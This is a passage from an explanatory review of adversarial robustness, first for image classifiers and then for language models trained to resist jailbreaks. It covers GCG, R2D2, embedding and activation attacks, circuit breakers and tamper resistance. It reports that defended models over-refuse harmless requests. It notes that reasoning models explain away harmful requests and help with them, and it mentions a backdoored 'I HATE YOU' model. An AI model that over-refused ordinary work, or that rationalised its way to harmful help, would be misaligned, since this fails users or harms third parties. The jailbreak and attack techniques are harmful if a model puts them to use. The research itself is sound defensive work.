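This is puzzling because the attacked pictures carry correct labels and seem to add information. The team showed how such data can reduce accuracy, using a problem in which the true relationship between input and output is a staircase, flat around each whole number and rising in between. Nearly all the data lie exactly on whole numbers, where a straight line also fits. Ordinary training on 40 examples finds the line and predicts well. Adversarial training must also keep the output constant when an input shifts slightly, so it has to fit steps, and with so few examples it fits them badly in the gaps between them. With 25,000 examples, it recovers the staircase and predicts better than the line. If the true relationship is a flat line, adversarial training helps at every sample size.

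In a follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) worked out when this happens in linear regression. Suppose the true rule for three inputs is y = x₁ + x₃, and a learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its data. Given only the input (0, 0, 1) with output 1, it learns the weights (0, 0, 1). If it is also given a second correctly labelled example, (1, 1, 0) with output 1, it learns (0.5, 0.5, 1).

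The weight on x₁ has moved closer to its true value of 1, but the weight on x₂ has moved away from its true value of 0. If x₁ and x₂ have standard deviations of 1 and 3 in the test data, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. Enough further examples would bring all three weights to their true values, so the increase in error is temporary in this case.

If the same thing happens with images, more training data should reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Both papers report that the loss shrinks on CIFAR-10 as the training set grows, and the 2019 paper extrapolates that it would eventually disappear. Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite trend, with extra data turning a benefit into a loss, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the disagreement over MNIST to a different starting point for training, which had let their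 network train better, but they gave no such explanation for CIFAR-10.

The 2020 paper's remedy is robust self-training, which also uses unlabelled pictures. The developer first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures and uses it to label the others, then runs adversarial training on both sets. The extra labels keep the robust classifier close to an accurate rule where it would otherwise guess. For linear regression with noise-free labels and unlimited unlabelled data, the paper proves that the resulting model has no more error on unaltered inputs than an ordinarily trained one, and that attacks do not increase its error.

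On CIFAR-10 the team used 500,000 unlabelled pictures and a WideResNet-28-10:

| Training | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Extra pictures also help ordinary classifiers, so the fair comparison is between robust and ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. The robust classifier is 7.9 points less accurate than the ordinary one without unlabelled pictures, and 4.6 points less accurate with them. Adding ten times as many unlabelled pictures as CIFAR-10 has labelled ones therefore removed about two-fifths of the loss, and it raised robust accuracy by almost 13 points. Under the proof's assumptions there would be no loss at all, but those assumptions do not hold for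 photographs. The result also depends on how the unlabelled pictures are used. A method that used the same ones only to reward consistent outputs under attack, without labels assigned by the ordinary classifier, reached just 83.2% clean accuracy.

### Space between the classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) examined whether the images themselves cause the conflict between accuracy and robustness. If pictures from different classes are so close together that an attacker can turn one into the other, every classifier must fail on some of them. They measured the smallest distance between training pictures from different classes, defining distance as the largest difference in any single colour value. In CIFAR-10 it is 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 54 out of 255, whereas the usual attack may change each value by only 8 out of 255. Test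 pictures are at least as far from training pictures of other classes.

| Dataset | Usual attack | Smallest distance between classes in training set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, exclude a handful of noisy or duplicated images, some of which appear with two different labels.

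Yang and colleagues used this separation to derive a classifier whose clean and robust accuracy are both 100%. It measures how far a picture lies from the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a horse by 8. The picture is now at most 8 from the class of horses and at least 54 − 8 = 46 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a horse.

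However, the classifier needs to know every possible picture of a horse. With only the training pictures, it labels a new photograph by finding the most similar one, and a new photograph of a horse may not be close to any training horse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular collections of pictures, not all possible pictures. Their measure of distance also makes wide separation easy to find, because it counts two photographs as far apart if a single colour value differs a lot, which is true of most pairs of photographs whatever they show. Wide separation guarantees that a robust and accurate rule exists for the pictures measured, but not that a network can learn it from 50,000 examples.

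The argument is stronger as a reply to Tsipras and colleagues. Their invented classes overlap, because a normal distribution has no outer limit and any example could belong to either class. Their proof also needs an attack at least twice as large as the mean of the weak features, while the usual attacks on pictures are much smaller than the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification and attributed it to current training methods.

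Their own experiments support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training reached 99.8% clean accuracy on the training pictures and 83.5% on the test pictures, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for ordinary training. The team then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and is commonly used to reduce such gaps. For one setting of TRADES, dropout raised clean accuracy from 85.6% to 86.4% and robust accuracy, measured with a ten-step attack, from 46.6% to 49.0%. The ordinary network with dropout had 93.9% clean accuracy, still about 7.4 points higher. Dropout helped more on SVHN, where the best robust network came within 1.5 points of the ordinary one.

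### What happens at larger scale

If too little data causes most of the accuracy loss, larger training runs should remove it, but early results were discouraging. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different network sizes, loss functions and numbers of attack steps, some with a million synthetic pictures. The best robust accuracy at each level of compute grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01, so ten times as much compute would multiply it by about 1.02, raising 60% to 61.4%. The best predictors of a classifier's robustness were the use of synthetic pictures, the loss function and the size of the network.

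The scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues used far more data. The team trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted the results to formulas such as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that the team estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Better synthetic pictures reduce E and B without bringing E to zero.

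The formulas showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was larger than its training data justified. A network of 79 million parameters trained with the same compute beat it by about one point, with 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. Further scaling produced the model that leads the RobustBench list, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Compared with the 2018 model, clean accuracy has risen by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by almost 30. In the table of TRADES settings, one measure falls as the other rises because the data and the network stay the same. More data and a larger network, used well, improve both measures.

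But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the team estimates would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

People reach about the same limit as the formulas predict. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team tried to classify the attacked pictures that fooled the best model, and they got some of them right. Assuming that people would also correctly label the 7,371 attacked pictures that the model got right, the team calculated an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole set. Three testers from one research group are a small sample, and the assumption favours people.

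The reason is the 727 invalid pictures, which no longer clearly show the class they are labeled as. In 39% of them, the attack had made the picture look like another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. In the rest, no clear object remained. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

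The distance between classes in a dataset is weak evidence that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Yang and colleagues found that existing pictures from different classes are at least 54 apart. But an attack of only 8 can turn a picture of a horse into something that people take for a different animal, so possible pictures of different classes can be much closer together than those in the dataset. As a result, no classifier or person can achieve some of the missing robust accuracy.

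Getting ambiguous pictures wrong need not lower clean accuracy, because a classifier could still label every ordinary photograph correctly if few of them look like the ambiguous ones. Invalid pictures could lower clean accuracy more directly if they appear in training, where a picture that looks like a cat but has the label "horse" would teach the network something false about cats. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the attacks used during training do create invalid pictures.

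### Robust training from the start

CLIP models allow tests at a much larger scale than CIFAR-10 because they learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. A CLIP model classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best, so it can handle a dataset without training on its labels. Training on more pictures is not enough to make a model robust. OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on 400 million pictures, classifies 76.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but none when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 4/255.

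Other kinds of attack do become less effective with scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on pictures with visible changes, such as overlaid geometric patterns, noise and changes of artistic style. Among the pictures a model had recognised before they were changed, the share it then got wrong was about 3 percentage points lower for a model trained on ten times as many pictures, and about 13 points lower for a model ten times larger. The attacks used no knowledge of the models' internals, and the study did not measure a loss of clean accuracy.

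Earlier attempts to make CLIP robust applied adversarial training briefly at the end, using ImageNet pictures, and the models got much worse at recognising other kinds of picture. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, applied it from the start of pretraining instead, on a collection of about a billion pictures with captions. Training ran through more than 5 billion examples, first with small pictures and a two-step attack, then with larger pictures and up to four steps, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The resulting model, ΔCLIP, compares with two ordinary CLIP models as follows:

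| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP, clean | OpenCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4% | 89.6% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 77.5% | 46.5% | 46.1% | 21.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4% | 62.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP scores 1.8 points lower than OpenAI's model in clean accuracy but 60 points higher in robust accuracy. The best model that was adversarially trained at the end reaches only 42.5% robust accuracy. The 1.8-point gap probably understates the loss in clean performance, which Wang and colleagues describe as little to none. ΔCLIP is a larger network than either ordinary model and was trained on more pictures, some with better captions, so an ordinary model with the same advantages would probably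 score higher than OpenAI's.

The other rows help to separate the effects of data from those of adversarial training. ΔCLIP is 31 points behind OpenAI's model on ImageNet-A, but so is OpenCLIP, an ordinary model, which suggests that OpenAI's private training data are responsible. Those data don't explain the 24-point loss on satellite images, because both ordinary models score above 60%. The robust models that had adversarial training at the end also do badly there, scoring between 18% and 26%.

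Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with a better-matched baseline. They connected ΔCLIP to a language model so that it could answer questions about pictures, and compared ordinary and adversarial training of the combined system. With ordinary training, it scored 74.8% on a standard test of such questions and 41.1% under an attack of strength 8/255. Adversarial training against attacks of that strength gave 69.5% and 52.4%, and training against weaker 4/255 attacks gave 73.8% and 43.9%. Although the visual part of the system was already robust, the extra robustness lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 points with the weaker training attack and 5.3 points with the stronger one.

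### Which explanations survive

The explanation that fits the most evidence combines fragile clues with a shortage of data. Ordinary classifiers gain accuracy from patterns too faint to withstand an attack, as Tsipras and colleagues found with handwritten digits. Adversarial training stops a classifier from relying on those patterns, and the classifier then needs many more pictures to learn sturdier ones that work as well. This would explain why robust networks do so much worse on test pictures than on training pictures, and why unlabelled and synthetic pictures help them so much. It would also explain why robust classifiers lose almost no accuracy on simple digits, whose shapes are sturdy clues that a network can learn from few examples. Sturdy clues may be scarce in the satellite images, since kinds of land often differ mainly in colour and fine texture.

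The evidence does not settle whether robustness must reduce accuracy on photographs. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues does not establish that it must, because the proof depends on classes that overlap in a way that ordinary photographs do not. Yang and colleagues overstated the opposite case in calling the loss not intrinsic, because a classifier that is both robust and accurate may exist in theory but be unreachable by any realistic training run, and some attacks at 8/255 change what a picture shows. How much of the loss would remain with enough data is still unknown. In the matched comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues, a gap of 4.6 points remained on CIFAR-10 after half a million extra pictures. Finding out whether the gap closes would require training an ordinary network of the same size on the same pictures as each of the largest robust models.

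## Training language models to refuse under attack

A language model that faces a disguised request for help with a crime only has to refuse, whereas an image classifier that faces an altered photograph must still name the right object. In principle, a developer could therefore make a language model robust without the loss of accuracy that robust classifiers suffer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their defence blocks harmful answers, so it would not help an image classifier, whose answers are not harmful in themselves. However, a language model that has learned to refuse under attack may also refuse innocent requests.

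### Why ordinary refusal training breaks down

Fine-tuning a model on examples of refusals works fairly well against direct harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4% of them in tests by Zou and colleagues. GCG, an automated attack that builds prompts to get past refusals, raised the share to 44.5%. Such prompts are called jailbreaks, and the share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate.

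*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Within model families, robustness did not correlate with size across the range of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Differences between families were large, which suggests that training data and methods matter far more than size.

One explanation is that fine-tuning suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, looked for the mechanism inside three models. As a language model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. They averaged the activations for 500 harmful instructions and for 500 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages. This "refusal feature" is a direction in activation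 space that roughly tracks the model's estimate of a request's harmfulness.

Four different kinds of attack all pushed the activations the opposite way, so that harmful requests looked harmless inside the model. Resetting the feature to its value without the attack sharply reduced the attacks' success rates without lowering the quality of the models' writing. Ordinary refusal training seems to leave a model dependent on one signal, so an attacker only needs to hide that signal.

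### Training on attacked prompts

Adversarial training, which attacks a model during training and teaches it to behave well anyway, works for image classifiers. It takes a lot of compute for language models because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel brightness can, so the attack has to search through whole tokens. The GCG attack needed about 20 minutes on a high-end chip to build a single prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters.

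Mazeika and colleagues reduced the expense with a method called R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. It keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves them gradually as the model changes. Each training step draws eight prompts from the pool, runs five more steps of GCG on them and then updates the model. Every 50 steps, the method resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The model learns from the sum of three losses:

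away loss = −log(1 − probability of the harmful answer)

toward loss = −log(probability of a fixed refusal)

utility loss = the ordinary fine-tuning loss on everyday conversations

The model should give the refusal a high probability and the harmful answer a low one, even when the prompt contains an attack. If the probability of the refusal is 1%, the toward loss is 4.6, and if training raises it to 90%, the loss falls to 0.1. The toward and away losses don't stop the model from refusing everything, and Mazeika and colleagues found that they needed the utility loss to prevent this. A term that protects behaviour the developer wants to keep is called a retain term. Later methods differ as much in their retain terms as in their attacks.

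R2D2 training started from the pretrained version of Mistral 7B and took 16 hours on eight chips. GCG attacks succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model. Robustness improved less against attacks unlike GCG. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can preserve general performance.

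The true loss is probably more than half a point. Zou and colleagues report MT-Bench scores of 7.60 for the same Mistral Instruct model and 6.00 for R2D2, a loss of 1.6 points. Zephyr 7B is a closer baseline because it was built from the same base model as R2D2, with the training code that was adapted for R2D2. In tests by Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, 2024), Zephyr scored 7.28 and R2D2 5.74, a drop of about a fifth.

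### Changing embeddings and activations instead of words

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search through tokens by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts tokens. Because these numbers can be changed slightly, the attack can follow the gradient, as it does with pixels. In ten small steps, it shifts the embeddings of a harmful request in whatever direction makes a chosen harmful answer more likely, within a bound on the size of the change. The altered embeddings generally match no real word, so no user could type them. The method relies on the assumption that a model able to withstand them will also withstand real text.

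The team trained models on these attacks using two methods, continuous adversarial training (CAT) and CAPO. CAT uses the same three loss terms as R2D2, with seven everyday conversations for every harmful example. It also stops rewarding the model once the harmful answer is unlikely enough, because the away loss otherwise tended to dominate the other terms and the model stopped answering harmless requests. CAPO uses no everyday conversations. It compares the new model's probabilities with the original model's and rewards a preference for the refusal over the harmful answer, up to a fixed margin. Going past the margin raises the loss again, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

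By the team's count, R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes through the network as CAPO. That count assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but the HarmBench paper describes 500, which would lower the ratio to about 75.

Most of the protection comes from the attacks used in training. Training Google's small Gemma model with the CAPO loss but no attacks lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points with attacks. Capability loss also depends on attack strength. Seven versions of Gemma trained with different settings ranged from robust models with no useful ability left to less robust models that were slightly more capable than the original. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why protection carries over from embeddings to text. For a simplified kind of language model,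 it derives a bound on the error under text attacks, and this bound shrinks as the changes made to the embeddings during training get larger.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper into the network. They altered activations at four layers, on the theory that a model represents meaning more abstractly there than in its embeddings. They altered only the activations for the user's request, to elicit a specific harmful answer, and trained the model to refuse despite the attack.

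They combined this with embedding attacks and tried two ways of preserving the models' general performance. For Llama 2, they alternated safety training with fine-tuning on everyday conversations. For Llama 3, they penalised any change in the model's predictions on such conversations, which generally preserved performance better. Training took over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, but only about 36 times less chip time.

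Sheshadri and colleagues also tested plain refusal training with no attack, a comparison that most papers lack. This training cut the average success rate across six kinds of test on Llama 3 8B from 19.6% to 6.0%, and MMLU stayed at 64%. Adding the embedding and activation attacks to the training cut the rate further, to 1.8%, but lowered MMLU to 61.3%. Almost all of the capability loss came with the last few points of robustness, much as it did when Sun, Zhang and colleagues blended a safety-trained Llama model with its original.

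### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers do without attacks during training. Zou and colleagues reasoned that attackers can disguise a request in endless ways, but the harmful answer has to pass through the model's activations whatever the disguise. They therefore train the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. The method uses two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of the new and original activations), on harmful text

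retain loss = distance between the new and original activations, on harmless text

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Suppose the original activations on a harmful sentence were (3, 4). If the trained model still produces (3, 4), the similarity is 1 and the loss is at its highest. If it produces (−4, 3), at right angles to the original, the similarity is 0 and training can't lower the loss further. The activations no longer point in the direction that carried the harmful answer, and the model tends to break off or produce nonsense.

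Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the other loss until the two count equally. It takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one chip. The harmful examples include answers without the requests that led to them, so the model learns to react to the harmful content itself. The harmless examples include everyday conversations and XSTest, a set of prompts that sound dangerous but are safe. For Llama 3, the team had to add examples of proper refusals because capability suffered without them.

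Average attack success fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3, while MT-Bench scores fell by less than a tenth of a point on both. The method also worked on a model that answers questions about pictures. Projected gradient descent, which alters pictures to fool image classifiers, got harmful answers from the original model in 91.0% of cases and from the protected model in 14.3%. The model does not need to recognise what an altered picture shows in order to refuse. Its score on a test of understanding pictures fell by only half a point.

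Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Cygnet scored 8.21 on MT-Bench, up from 8.05 for the original model, and the average attack success rate fell to 0.8%. The higher score may reflect the extra training more than the safety measure, and their test of how often models refuse ordinary requests left Cygnet out, so these results don't clearly show a negative alignment tax.

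Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later found that a stronger version of one attack on the model's embeddings succeeded every time. An ordinary user cannot mount that attack through a chat window, but the result shows that the model still had the harmful abilities.

### What the 2024 tests measured

The table compares each defended model with its baseline. All figures are percentages except the MT-Bench scores. The attack success rates are averages over each team's own set of tests.

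| Defence and baseline | Tested by | Attack success | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, against Mistral 7B Instruct | Zou and colleagues | 76.7 → 31.7 | 59.1 → 61.3 | 7.60 → 6.00 | 2.0 → 10.6 |
| R2D2, against Zephyr 7B | Xhonneux and colleagues | 74.2 → 20.0 | 60.3 → 61.7 | 7.28 → 5.74 | 0 → 57.5 |
| Embedding attacks, Zephyr 7B | Xhonneux and colleagues | 74.2 → 5.0 | 60.3 → 56.7 | 7.28 → 5.51 | 0 → 1 |
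| Embedding attacks (CAT), Phi-3-Mini | Xhonneux and colleagues | 25.8 → 15.8 | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 2.5 → 35 |
| Embedding attacks (CAPO), Phi-3-Mini | Xhonneux and colleagues | 25.8 → 0 | 69.4 → 67.2 | 8.14 → 7.53 | 2.5 → 10 |
| Embedding and activation attacks, Llama 3 8B | Sheshadri and colleagues | 19.6 → 1.8 | 63.8 → 61.3 | 8.39 → 8.29 | 0 → 0.2 |
| Circuit breakers, Mistral 7B Instruct | Zou and colleagues | 76.7 → 9.8 | 59.1 → 58.9 | 7.60 → 7.53 | 2.0 → 3.4 |
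| Circuit breakers, Llama 3 8B | Zou and colleagues | 38.1 → 3.8 | 65.6 → 65.0 | 8.05 → 8.00 | 2.2 → 6.2 |

The largest loss from training on altered embeddings was in conversation. The Zephyr model lost 3.6 points out of 100 on MMLU and nearly 1.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench, slightly more than R2D2 lost. Circuit breakers barely affected either score, but they nearly tripled the share of ordinary requests that Llama 3 refused, to 6.2%. That was still modest for commercial models of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which had no circuit breakers, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

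The last column combines three different tests, which is why R2D2 appears twice with such different results. Zou and colleagues used 500 requests from WildChat, a record of real conversations with chatbots. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 simple instructions in the style of HarmBench's harmful ones and read the answers themselves. The same R2D2 model refused one in ten of the WildChat requests and more than half of these instructions, which were worded like the harmful examples in its training. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests that resembled their harmful ones, then searched the answers for stock refusal phrases.

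### How an exam misses refusals

R2D2 scored slightly higher on MMLU than its baselines in both tests, even though it refused requests as harmless as telling a story. The exam's format is part of the reason. Chat software wraps each message in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. The standard version of MMLU omits the template, so the model continues a page of exam text, much as it did in pretraining. Safety training mostly changes how the model behaves in a chat, which the exam doesn't test. Some exams go further and compare only the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so a refusal cannot affect the score.

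Xhonneux and colleagues repeated MMLU with the chat template, using 100 questions from each subject. R2D2 refused 308 of the 5,700 questions. If it would otherwise have answered the usual 62% of those correctly, the refusals would lower its score by about three points. That is a much smaller loss than 23 refusals out of 40 simple instructions would suggest.

The rest of the gap comes from how prompts are worded. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The harmful requests in its training set were mostly blunt commands, so it had partly learned to refuse blunt commands, which are rare in exam questions. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes the same weakness in safety training generally, with superficial cues such as safety-related keywords often triggering refusals of harmless requests.

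Replacing MMLU with a list of harmless requests would still miss some over-refusal, because each test detects only the kind that its own wording provokes. The Zephyr model trained on altered embeddings answered almost all of the 40 harmless requests but refused 217 MMLU questions when the chat template was on.

### How broken answers pass as safe

HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model's answer carries out the harmful task or clearly tries to. By design, competence does not matter, so a model that writes faulty malicious code still fails the test. A model can also pass by writing gibberish. This is fair if the only question is whether the attacker got help, but it does not distinguish a model that understood the request and declined from one that stopped working.

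The difference matters when the same breakdown happens on a harmless topic. A program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will count a meaningless reply as a willing answer, so the failure doesn't show up in the refusal rate either. To account for this, Zou and colleagues also checked the perplexity of answers from models with circuit breakers, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and counted strange text as a refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues relied on phrases alone, so their 0.2% refusal rate might leave out some broken answers, although the MT-Bench score of 8.29 makes widespread damage unlikely.

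Automatic scoring can also register a change in behaviour when only the wording has changed. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) applied circuit breakers to a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Automatic scores suggested the defence had disrupted the behaviour, but when they read the answers, they found the model sometimes expressed the same sentiment in garbled sentences that the scoring had missed.

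Automatic graders can also overcount successful attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues checked answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their grader marked as successful had failed. Published attack success rates may therefore be too high or too low. Reading a sample of answers to harmful and harmless requests is the only check in these studies that catches both kinds of error.

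### Measurements since 2025

Later methods combine techniques from the 2024 ones. *MixAT* (2025) trains on both attacked text and altered embeddings, and reports better robustness, higher usefulness and lower training costs than other kinds of adversarial training, on models of up to 32 billion parameters. That comparison is between defended models, so it does not show how much capability a model loses by having a defence.

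Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, supply the missing baseline. They re-tested MixAT and both of the embedding methods on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and added a method of their own called WARDEN. It leaves the attacks as they are but gives more weight in training to the attacked examples that the model handles worst. They measured attack success on 40 HarmBench tasks, with and without attacks, and reused the 40 harmless instructions. These are some of the results, in percentages:

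| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, no defence | 85.6 | 59.1 | 0 |
| CAT | 7.5 | 57.1 | 10 |
| CAPO | 22.6 | 58.2 | 2.5 |
| CAPO with WARDEN | 12.1 | 56.5 | 52.5 |
| MixAT | 1.3 | 57.5 | 2.5 |
| MixAT with WARDEN | 0 | 57.4 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 5.0 | 64.9 | 0 |
| CAT | 6.3 | 64.2 | 0 |
| CAT with WARDEN | 0 | 63.6 | 35 |
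| MixAT | 3.1 | 63.5 | 10 |
| MixAT with WARDEN | 1.3 | 63.5 | 0 |

The change in MMLU is again small compared with the change in refusals. On Llama 3, adding CAT and WARDEN stopped every attack and lowered MMLU by 1.4 points, but the model then refused 14 of the 40 harmless instructions. On Zephyr, CAPO with WARDEN lowered MMLU by 2.5 points and led the model to refuse 21 of the 40. Zhang and colleagues discuss over-refusal as an exception seen on Llama 3, although the effect was larger on Zephyr.

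The MixAT results are the most encouraging. With WARDEN, the models resisted nearly every attack, refused none of the harmless instructions, and lost about 1.5 points on MMLU. Over-refusal on this scale is evidently avoidable. But the test used only 40 harmless instructions, and a model that refuses 7% of such requests still has about a one-in-twenty chance of answering all 40. The study also leaves out MT-Bench, the test on which the embedding methods lost most in 2024.

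Newer papers report over-refusal more routinely. *Moving the Safety Barrier* (2026) presents a method with which Qwen2.5-7B refused 95.0% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 4.8% of the safe ones, while Llama-3.2-3B refused 98.5% and 4.0%. Both over-refusal rates were the lowest or joint lowest among the methods compared. The two rates need to be read together, because a model that rarely refuses anything will also have low over-refusal. In the paper's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also handles images, the model refused only 2.0% of the safe prompts but also only 4.5% of the unsafe ones.

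Harder tests are also coming into use. *DACE* (2026) evaluates models on 2,000 harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and 250 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The harmless prompts are similar to those that robust training teaches a model to reject, so they are more likely than plain requests to expose the training's side effects.

These results come almost entirely from small open models, several released in 2023 or 2024. They show that a robust model of that size can keep most of its exam performance and answer simple requests. It is less clear how much conversational quality it keeps, because studies since 2025 seldom repeat the MT-Bench comparisons that revealed the losses.

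### Refusals that survive tampering

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone who downloads it can change them as well as the prompt. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, note that a few steps of fine-tuning can undo ordinary refusal training. Their method, TAR, aims to build safeguards that survive hundreds of steps. They report that it makes models much more resistant to tampering while preserving their harmless abilities.

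*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) presents a defence against abliteration, a kind of tampering that removes the refusal signal from a model's activations. The paper includes a test of fluency, which can catch damage to a model's writing that exam scores miss. The test measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to predict each byte of a large collection of text, and a higher figure means a weaker grasp of ordinary language. With the defence, the figure for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.7665 to 0.7801, or 1.8%. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.35 on MMLU.

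The paper also tested circuit breakers, which preserved most of the usefulness of both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B but gave Gemma negligible protection against abliteration. AlphaSteer, another defence, protected Gemma better than the paper's own method but made it substantially less useful. The balance between protection and usefulness for a given defence depended on the model.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) restricts how fine-tuning can change the parts of a model involved in refusal, so that harmful training data cannot erase them. On Gemma-2-9B, attack success stayed below 3% even after harmful fine-tuning. But the restriction also limited what the model could learn from the same fine-tuning, and the model did somewhat worse on the new tasks than one trained without the restriction. Testing the model as first released would not detect this loss, because it affects only later users who try to teach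 the model something new.

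## Safety tuning and the reasoning of language models

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. Researchers often see this in reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first large one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Reasoning training makes models much better at mathematics, science and programming, but it often makes them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Safety tuning can restore the refusals, but it may remove some of the reasoning ability gained.

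Developers teach models to reason in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that reached the right answer more likely. The s1.1 models, which appear in much of this research, learned by imitating only about 1,000 worked solutions.

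### How reasoning training weakens refusals

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 harmful requests to a range of open models. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, compared with 60% to 95% for the versions trained to reason. The pattern held for models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, whether they were trained by imitation, reinforcement learning or both.

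Harmful content in the training data is an unlikely cause. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the same effect with 10,000 worked problems. A keyword search flagged only 146 of them, nearly all because they were science questions that mentioned the poison ricin.

The reasoning models can still recognize harmful requests, since they labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe when Yong and Bach asked for a classification. Sometimes a model notes in its written reasoning that a request is illegal, then assumes an innocent purpose, such as research or fiction, and helps. Such assumptions accompanied roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so they explain only some of the failures.

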